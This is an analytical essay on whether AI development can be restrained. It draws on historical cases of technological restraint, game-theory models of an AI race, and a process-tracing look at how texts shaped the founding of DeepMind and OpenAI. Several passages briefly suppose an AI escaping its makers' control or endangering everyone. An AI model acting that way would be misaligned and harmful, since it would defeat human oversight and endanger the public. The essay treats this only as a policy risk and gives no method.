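President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to the White House that such weapons would give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, while the United States already had nuclear arms. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned states from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

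The last case is strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to control. The government treated it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which quickly spread abroad. Two years later the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have scrambled telephone calls while letting the authorities recover the keys. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the chip, and the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in it. The government took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining export controls in 2000. Campaigners had used public argument to defeat restraint, with the support of business.

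| | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning and germline editing | Nuclear power | CFCs | Biological weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit forgone | Small | Uncertain and distant | Large | Small once substitutes existed | Small for nuclear powers | Large |
| Capable actors | Dozens of laboratories | Many laboratories | About 30 countries | A few dozen producers | Dozens of states | Anyone with a computer |
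| Verification | Moderate, through funders | Hard before a birth | Easy | Fairly easy, partly by sampling air | Very hard | Nearly impossible |
| Substitutes | Safer experiments | Other fertility treatment | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Other chemicals | Nuclear and conventional arms | Foreign encryption products |
| Triggering event | Berg's planned experiment | Dolly; the edited twins | Fukushima, in Germany | Ozone hole | No single event | None |
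| Duration | Seven months for the full pause | Since 1997, with a known breach in editing | 35 years without a lasting new start in the US; Germany ongoing | Since 1987 | Since 1972, with some 20 years of Soviet cheating | Ended between 1996 and 2000 |

### What public argument can take credit for

American reactor building began to decline before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which many people blame for ending it. Costs had been rising since around 1970, and in 1978 builders started the last reactor before a long gap in construction. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build. Utilities would probably have cancelled many plants even without protesters. Heninger doesn't know whether activists deliberately drove up costs through regulation or whether regulators had little reason to want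 plants built.

Germany is better evidence that politics mattered. Merkel's government had chosen to keep its reactors, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan. France kept its reactors after the same accident and still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. It had built them after the oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. Fukushima alone therefore can't explain the German decision. A strong anti-nuclear movement that had been organising for decades is plausibly part of the explanation.

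The size of the temptation is also uncertain. Heninger estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear could save $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year, if better regulation made American reactors much cheaper. The same amount of nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution if it replaced coal, but only about 2,000 if it replaced natural gas. The lower figure is becoming more relevant because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022.

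A technology may also benefit society without tempting a company to pursue it. A utility, for example, doesn't earn more because its neighbours have healthier lungs. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as its biggest reason for doubting that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation may have been weak in military cases too. The forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?*, which relies on a single article about each ban, suggests that states gave up chemical weapons partly because masks protected soldiers and the wind could blow the gas back. If that is right, the moral arguments were against a weapon that generals didn't much want.

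It's also easy to make the reverse mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas warns that this hides decisions people made because of risk, treaties or public pressure. The best evidence of restraint comes from cases where someone had a working technology and a buyer and still stopped.

Argument among scientists may need to persuade far fewer people. AI Impacts describes how opposition from climate scientists and activists kept researchers from studying geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles that reflect sunlight). The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold. Rising concern about warming may account for some of that growth, but a prestigious person in a small field evidently can have a large influence.

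### Delay is not abandonment

The scientists at Asilomar mostly postponed dangerous research, though they are sometimes cited as an example of scientists giving it up. Regulation and costs stopped the growth of nuclear power in the United States, but the country never gave it up. American officials predicted in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, and it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no new plant would be built until 2023. He admits in a note that this comparison isn't quite fair, because it measures from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. The gap from start to start is 35 years.

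A restraint on a technology can weaken even after decades if somebody rich enough wants the technology, and AI is now helping to end the restraint on nuclear power. Technology companies are major backers of an American nuclear revival because they need electricity for data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The AI Now Institute objects in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* that the government is fast-tracking reactors in ways that raise safety concerns.

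Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if nobody gives it up, but the case for a pause depends on what people learn during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people can't undo once they have built it, but whose dangers they can learn about by waiting. Suppose it has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of doing harm of 500. Building it now is worth 40 on average (90 minus 50). Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the benefit by 5%. If people learn during that year whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 85.5, because they build it only if it isn't. If they learn nothing and build it anyway, waiting is worth 35.5 (85.5 minus 50), which is less than building it now.

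One worry about pausing AI is that chips would keep improving, so AI would leap ahead as soon as the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for another technology that leapt ahead in this way and finds none. This is mildly reassuring, though few technologies depend as heavily as AI on an input that other industries would keep improving.

### Where AI stands

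Giving up AI would mean forgoing more benefit than giving up most of the six other technologies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons have great military value but little economic value, whereas AI has both. AI companies can also charge for much of the good their products do, and the investors in Anthropic's November share sale evidently expect them to. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a project needed a long effort with nothing to sell along the way, and AI companies have something to sell at every stage. The comparison is more favourable to restraint only for the most dangerous systems. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, however much they might earn from a safe one. Her point is sound, but only people who believe the danger is real will hold back because of it.

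Existing AI may be the best substitute for riskier AI. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. People would still have extremely capable systems during the pause, so they would give up much less than if development had stopped today. But older models would not be an adequate substitute for military use if one more year of development would bring a decisive advantage, because a rival might build the newer system.

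The number of *capable actors* is more encouraging. Heninger notes that at several stages of the AI supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so relatively few would have to agree. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this may not last, because the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and researchers keep publishing ways to train models efficiently across scattered computers. Partial restraint may also be less useful for AI than for nuclear power. When Germany closed its reactors, it removed the risk of an accident in those reactors, whatever France did. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a country would gain little protection by refusing to build one itself.

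Rivalry among a few actors doesn't always lead to a race. Grace compares several simple games between two sides that can either build or hold back. In one, a side loses one unit if it builds, and takes ten units from the other if it builds alone. Each side does better by building, whether or not the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either side builds, in which case each side loses ten units. One side's average results are now as follows.

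| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best by doing what it expects the other to do. This is an *assurance game*, in which both would rather hold back if they could count on each other. Grace stresses that her numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If destruction means a loss of *L* units and has probability *p*, building alone brings −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − *Lp* on average, which is negative when *p* is above 9/(10 + *L*). With Grace's loss of ten units, a side would rather hold back with the other only if the probability of destruction exceeds 45%, and few people think it is that high. But ten units is a small loss for human extinction. With a loss of 100, the threshold is about 8%, within the 5 to 10% that Grace gives for the median machine-learning researcher she surveyed.

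The atomic bomb shows how a *triggering event* can make leaders consider proposals that would normally seem naive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered handing nuclear technology to an international body. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. AI incidents in 2026, such as the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, have led to demands for reporting and repair. A worse accident might produce stronger demands, but it might also come too late. *The Closing Window* cautions that people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after they have crossed it.

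*Verification* might or might not be feasible for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, though weaker predecessors did fail. Its outlook is cautiously optimistic for AI that needs a great deal of computing power, because inspectors could count chips and check data centres. The comparison with biological weapons is more worrying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that decades of negotiation never produced formal verification for them. Much of the equipment also has peaceful uses, as AI chips do. If developers come to need fewer chips, AI will be less like nuclear missiles and more like biological weapons or the encryption program PGP.

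The last comparison is duration. Heninger thinks most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, while Anthropic is postponing its next model by at least six weeks. An agreement between states could last longer, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that it can last only while each side has time to respond if the other cheats. Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a secret project, and the other side needs eight months to restart its own work. The response then takes a year, so the agreement is safe as long as a cheater needs more than a year to gain a decisive lead. If a cheater would need four years at first, and better chips and methods halve that time every two years, the agreement stops being safe after four years, a year before Plan A's pause would end. Heninger expects progress in methods to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move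 to other industries. If the slowdown means the time halves only every four years, the agreement is safe for eight years.

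## Finding out whether belief in inevitability helps to make it true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton told a story about a financially sound bank that failed because its customers believed a rumour that it was in trouble. They hurried to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone on the same day. Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Each depositor behaved sensibly, because once the others were queuing, anyone who trusted the accounts and stayed at home stood to lose their savings.

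The inevitability claim might work in the same way. An investor who thinks somebody will soon build superhuman AI wants to own part of the company that does, so she invests and the company buys chips. An engineer who worries about the technology but thinks it is coming anyway takes a job at a frontier AI company to have some influence over it. A legislator who thinks a limit would only send the work abroad drops the limit. None of them needs to want AI sooner, but their choices leave AI development with more money, more talent and fewer legal limits. The next person who asks whether anyone can stop AI then has a better reason to answer no.

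A self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at first. If companies would have built the same systems at the same time whatever people believed, the belief is just correct. The strength of the feedback matters too. Suppose people estimate the chance that a system will exist within five years, and each time they raise their estimate by ten percentage points, their actions raise the true chance by five. A persuasive essay raises the estimate by ten points, so the true chance rises by five. People notice and raise their estimate by five more, which adds another two and a half points to the true chance, and so on. In the end the true chance is ten points higher. If people's actions add only two points for every ten, it ends up just two and a half points higher.

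### A forecast that organised an industry

The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how forecasts and promises about a technology affect the people who develop it. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described how promises turn into requirements. Engineers promise a result to win funding, and once the funder has paid and competitors have heard about the promise, the engineers have to deliver.

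Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. A chip maker can't keep up such a pace alone, because it needs finer lenses, purer chemicals and new design software from other firms, all of which take years to develop. A lens maker loses sales if it is ready three years too early or too late. From the early 1990s American chip companies published a joint roadmap of what each part of the industry had to achieve by which year, and companies in Asia and Europe later joined. Moore's forecast had become a schedule that each firm could rely on because the other firms were relying on it too.

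Companies could keep to the schedule only while it was physically possible. As components shrank, they began to miss their dates, and Intel released one generation of chips about three years late. The industry stopped publishing the roadmap in 2016, although everyone in it still had good reason to want the forecast to hold. Confidence helped American nuclear power even less, and the industry fell far short of the official forecasts.

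In AI, as in the chip industry, many firms have to move together. A utility that builds a power station for data centres is betting on AI models that nobody has trained yet. Governments make similar bets. *The Stories We Govern By* summarises a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this locks governments in, because they then have to earn a return on their investments and deliver what they promised.

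Expectations can also push towards restraint. CFC producers resumed their research on substitutes because they expected new laws.

### When a belief about a rival decides the outcome

A belief about what rivals will do can help make itself true only if it changes what each side should do, which depends on the payoffs. Suppose two governments can each race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. The payoffs below are for one side in two versions of this situation, which differ only in what a side gains by racing alone.

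| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then brings 4*q* on average. In the assurance game, racing brings 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is better when 4*q* > 2 + *q*, or *q* > 2/3.

If each government puts the chance of the other's restraint at 75%, restraint has an expected payoff of 3 and racing 2.75, so both restrain. Now suppose that alarming speeches and news reports lower the estimate to 60%. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, and the reports turn out to be right. Only the estimates changed, as with Merton's bank. If the governments had started at 95%, the same drop of 15 points would have left them at 80%, and both would still have restrained. A government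 that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, should race, which means that even in the assurance game restraint requires some reason for trust.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If the payoff for racing alone is 5 and the rival shows restraint with probability *q*, racing brings 2 + 3*q* on average, which is always more than the 4*q* from restraint. Both sides therefore race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. A government's beliefs about its rival don't change its choice, because even if it is certain the rival will show restraint, it prefers 5 to 4.

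Beliefs about the prize still matter, however. If racing alone brings *T*, a side should restrain when *q* is above 2/(6 − *T*). It needs 67% confidence when *T* is 3 and 80% when *T* is 3.5, and when *T* is above 4 no level of confidence is enough. In real life, *T* is an estimate. Leaders will lower it if they come to think that a hastily built AI would probably escape their control, and raise it if they come to think that the winner will dominate the world. An argument about AI can therefore change which game they think they are playing.

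### Which game AI resembles

Grace's race became an assurance game once the danger of destruction passed a threshold. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, leaves out the cost of building and gets a simpler threshold. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the probability of a catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal.

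This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to *lose* the race, because it compares building alone with a world in which nobody builds, and a side doesn't lose the race in either case. The omission is surprising, since people who favour racing usually stress how terrible it would be if China won.

The more a side fears losing, the more it has to trust its rival before restraint makes sense. Suppose that winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, building carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. If the rival restrains, building leaves a side worse off by 1 on average (a gain of 0.8 minus a loss of 1.8). If the rival builds, joining in leaves a side better off by 0.8 when losing the race is worth −1, and by 2.4 when it is worth −5. A side should therefore restrain if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too when losing is worth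 −1, but it has to be 71% sure when losing is worth −5. Talk about the horror of losing to China can start a race between two sides that would both have preferred to hold back.

One reader of the essay objected that leaders don't weigh these outcomes as humanity would. An ageing leader who believes superintelligence could let him live more or less forever may value winning almost as much as he fears a catastrophe. That would put his threshold close to 50%, and few people think the danger is that high.

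In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want to race and conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also be deadly to the state that built it if that state lost control. And a few people in charge of such a system could override an elected government. So anyone who accepts the main reason for racing also has reasons to prefer that nobody races.

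This argument applies only to AI that brings a sudden leap in power. If AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, Katzke and Futerman say, rivals can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. The prisoner's dilemma seems to fit that kind of AI better, since being ahead is profitable and probably won't kill anyone. RAND, an American research organisation, has published work on both games, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, whose title names the more pessimistic of the two. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

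Leaders' statements give mixed evidence about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States would keep leading China. The month before, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma, because they focus on winning and don't mention the danger. But Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. That is high enough for an assurance game if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Xi Jinping also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech.

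Such statements are weak evidence, since a government that intends to race gains from talking about cooperation if its rival believes it, and one that is willing to hold back may talk tough to get better terms. Actions are harder to fake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought the winner would take everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips, unless the seller lobbied hard enough. They also see less secrecy on both sides than there was in the nuclear arms race.

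AI may well be both games at once. Competition over coding assistants and advertising tools looks like a prisoner's dilemma, while competition over a system that its own makers think might kill them looks like an assurance game. But the same companies build both, often with the same chips, and nobody can say exactly where one ends and the other begins. Which game a leader thinks they are in therefore depends heavily on their estimate of the danger, which people can argue about.

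The more rivals a company has, the surer it has to be of each one. Suppose a company in the assurance game has five rivals, and restraint benefits it only if all of them restrain too. If each rival decides independently, the company has to be about 92% sure of each one to have the required two-thirds confidence in all five, because 0.92 to the fifth power is roughly 2/3. With a law that binds all six companies, it wouldn't have to guess about each rival separately.

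### The race narrative

The *race narrative* is the account of AI as a contest that rivals will win if one's own side slows down. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early about this narrative in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated it as a risk separate from that of an actual race, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also wanted researchers to look for other ways of describing AI development that would foster collaboration. They thought the narrative had some basis in fact, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitions for global leadership.

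Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China is not obviously racing, at least in public, but think it may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense, because the belief would start out false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes a similar view and adds that the race to human-level AI is really among mostly American companies.

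There is some evidence for a Chinese race, though. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan of investment and a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both are signs that the government takes AI very seriously, but it might do the same if it only wanted a strong industry. An American official who mistakes industrial policy for a race to superintelligence will put *q* too low.

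American politicians use the narrative mainly to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the narrative limits ambition at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. But Cruz's party often opposes business regulation, so he might have opposed the same rules on other grounds even if China had no AI industry.

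### What the hearings and manifestos can show

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* comes closest to showing that the belief influences lawmakers. Rachel Leach analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She recorded each witness's employer, sorted statements of one to six lines into themes, and wrote memos on recurring assumptions about AI. She found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values.

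Leach thinks the senators got these ideas from the industry, whose representatives she counts as ten of sixteen participants. But her own list has 21 witnesses, with eight only in the technology industry and three partly in it. The industry was still the largest group, at about half the witnesses rather than nearly two thirds.

The order of the hearings is also a problem. Senator Cory Booker used the metaphor of the genie and the bottle at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally of Nvidia used it at the third, in September. Booker could have picked it up from someone else in the industry, but he can't have got it from Dally's testimony, and it is an old figure of speech that anyone might use.

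Senator Blumenthal's doubt about a pause is the clearest case in the study of a belief that seems to affect a decision. But right after expressing it, he compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. That complaint fits poorly with Leach's reading that he had given up on meaningful legislation. About six weeks later, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop powerful AI. If belief in inevitability affected Blumenthal, it probably moved him from asking *whether* companies should build such systems to asking *how*. Congress enacted neither a pause nor the licensing proposal.

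In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared three manifestos on their vision of the future, their social values, their view of science and how much room they leave for human choice. The manifestos are by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which opposes AI that harms marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

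Some warnings about AI predict harm only if people fail to prevent it. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments stop the development of superintelligence, and it wants them to build an off switch. DAIR holds that people can refuse to build a harmful system even when it is technically feasible. Both are trying to make their own forecasts false. A reader who believes them has a reason to act, whereas a reader who believes that AI is coming whatever anyone does has no reason to resist it. Calling both beliefs determinism obscures this difference, which matters most to whether a prophecy is self-fulfilling.

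Three manifestos are also a small sample, and one prominent text from each group can't show how common these views are. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded, sentence by sentence, 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The dominant account combined utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress. Uncritical faith in technology generally became more common after the launch of ChatGPT, though the executives also became more polarised. The timing suggests that events also influenced beliefs, because it is easier to share a company's confidence when hundreds of millions of people use its product.

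None of these studies can show whether the texts changed what anyone did. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and Pérez-Urbina declines to speculate about effects on audiences. Their restraint is sensible, because when a text and a policy contain the same idea, the text may have influenced the policy, but the idea in both may also have come from the same lobbyist or newspaper.

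### Cause or excuse

People may say that AI is inevitable because the claim suits them. It helps a company that wants to avoid regulation, and an engineer with a large salary may find it comforting. Leach notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that strict rules could stifle it. These statements can be consistent if the witnesses meant that AI will arrive somewhere but America could lose its lead. Without an explanation like this, the contradiction suggests that they chose whichever claim helped them at the time.

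Interests can make a belief look influential when it isn't. Suppose 100 legislators think AI is inevitable and 100 don't. AI companies have donated to 80 of the believers and 20 of the others. Whatever their belief, 70% of the legislators who received donations oppose limits on AI, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Then 60 of the 100 believers oppose limits, but only 30 of the 100 others do. The belief seems to double the opposition, although it has no effect. To discover this, a researcher would have to compare believers with non-believers separately among legislators who received donations and among those who didn't.

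Private statements are also useful evidence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 *Axios* report that President Biden's senior officials had been unusually blunt in background conversations. They talked in public about misinformation and lost jobs, but by this account they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. People normally make excuses in public, so this is some evidence that the belief was sincere and guided their decisions. Internal memos would be stronger evidence, since officials who brief journalists are still trying to make an impression.

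A forecast can also help to prevent what it predicts. In 1936 Merton suggested that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent that misery. A forecast that superintelligence is close may hasten its arrival by attracting investors who want a share of the profits, and also delay it by alarming voters who want limits. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that its writers meant as a warning, could speed up development if investors take it more seriously than legislators do. The net effect depends on who believes the forecast and what they can do about it, so it may change from year to year.

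The best test is to see what people do when the belief turns out to be wrong. Many of the physicists who urged the Allies to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, but the German army had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the American project because of that fear, learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, and he left. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The belief was plainly a cause of Rotblat's work on the bomb and probably helped to start the project as a whole, but by 1944 the war with Japan and the momentum of an enormous programme were enough to keep it going. A similar test for AI would come if inspectors established that China had no project to build superintelligence. If American companies and officials carried on at the same speed, the Chinese threat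 was not driving them.

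## Tracing an idea from a text to a decision about AI

In 1985, some forty years after he left the bomb project, Rotblat published his account of leaving. Other records confirm that he left, but the evidence for his reason is mainly his own word. Much of what people say about books and AI rests on the same kind of evidence. A founder remembers a book or a quarrel, journalists repeat the story, and eventually it becomes the accepted explanation for why a company exists.

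*Process tracing* means testing a causal claim by checking each link between a supposed cause and a decision against dated evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that researchers have to describe each step properly before they can say what caused what. One of his examples is Nina Tannenwald's argument that horror at the atomic bombings of 1945 created a taboo, which later kept American leaders from using nuclear weapons. She first had to establish that people were horrified, how widespread the horror was, and that it amounted to a taboo.

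### What to look for

A claim that a text changed a decision about AI has five parts to check.

| Part of the claim | What would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated text | A copy from before the decision | The text appeared afterwards |
| A reader with power | A letter or post from the time that mentions the text | The person who decided hadn't come across it |
| A recorded reason | A private note from the time that gives the text's argument | Notes from the time give a different reason |
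| A decision | A contract, policy or vote that departs from earlier plans | The plan was the same before anyone read the text |
| Rival explanations | They predict things that didn't happen | They explain the decision just as well without the text |

Collier sorts evidence into four tests. A claim must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing proves little. A *smoking gun* strongly confirms a claim, though failing to find one weakens it only modestly. A *straw in the wind* makes a claim slightly more or less likely, and a *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Andrew Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, adds that even a smoking gun doesn't exclude other explanations, since a decision can have more than one cause.

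In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer methods that use probabilities to treat these tests as matters of degree. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a book caused somebody to found a company. This figure and the others below are invented.

| Evidence | Its probability if the book mattered | Its probability if it didn't | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
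|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder read the book first (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| A private note from the time gives the book as the reason (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

As the first row shows, "she had read it" is weak support when the book was a best-seller, because many people in her position had also read it and didn't found anything.

### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, began in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* two years earlier, so the idea came before the company. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an American conference for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been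 writing about superintelligence for about a decade, and he introduced them to Peter Thiel, who invested in their company. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, gives much the same account and adds that Thiel paid for the conference.

These accounts agree, but both date from long afterwards and may rely on the same few people's memories. They are good evidence that Yudkowsky's circle brought the founders and Thiel together, but much weaker evidence that anything Yudkowsky wrote persuaded Thiel to invest. Hassabis says he caught Thiel's attention by talking about chess. A second *Book review* of Mallaby's history suggests that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had given up investing further because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Those reasons sound more like an investor's preferences than a conviction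 about the fate of humanity.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is a clearer case of a text influencing an investor. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, became worried about AI, and later put money into DeepMind. He has since spent much of his time and fortune on reducing the risks of AI, as one would expect if the essays changed his mind. But his fund invested only in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The best-documented effect of Yudkowsky's writing was therefore a small investment, and he had a larger effect on DeepMind because he knew Thiel.

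### Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that true AI could be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, if people failed to manage its development carefully. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described the dense book as a surprise best-seller shortly before OpenAI launched that December.

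In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of his posts, dates them to 2015, before OpenAI existed. Elon Musk had publicly recommended the book in the summer of 2014. Both men knew the book before OpenAI was founded, so the claim that the book led to OpenAI passes its hoop test.

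Their reasons appear in emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and the company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of them, begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a mission and a board, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

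The recorded reason for founding OpenAI was the claim that AI would be developed anyway, combined with distrust of Google. None of the 2015 emails about the founding mentions Bostrom's book. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* collects the evidence of distrust, including Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, might create an "AGI dictatorship". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

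Distrust of Google may have worked together with Bostrom's book, even though it looks like a rival explanation. Collier's addendum credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with pointing out that rival explanations are often compatible. Bostrom argued that whoever built the first superintelligence might gain power over everybody else. Someone who believes that has a much stronger reason to worry about Google's lead than someone who thinks AI will just produce better search results. It is plausible that the book convinced Musk and Altman that the stakes were high and that Google's lead made them want to act quickly. But both were ambitious and wanted to work on whatever mattered most, so they might have started a rival laboratory without any philosopher's influence.

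Musk gave a simpler explanation in a television interview, saying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously. In one version of their quarrel, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, while *The New York Times* places it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. By that July, Altman had proposed the project and Musk had agreed to the outline. If the *Times* has the date right, that quarrel can't have started the company, though earlier arguments with Page might have contributed. Even an honest account given years later isn't a reliable record of why someone acted.

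The emails are better evidence, but lawyers and publicists chose which ones to release. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes Altman calling Musk a competitor. OpenAI published some of the emails to show that Musk had questioned its non-profit structure, quoting him as saying it "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would be better. Its summary leaves out the sentence in between, where Musk objects that paying staff partly in stock from Altman's investment firm, Y Combinator, would muddy their incentives. A reader of the archive also noticed that one sentence about a non-solicitation agreement is worded differently in the court exhibit and OpenAI's copy. If a letter naming Bostrom exists, neither side had an obvious reason to publish it, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the book's influence.

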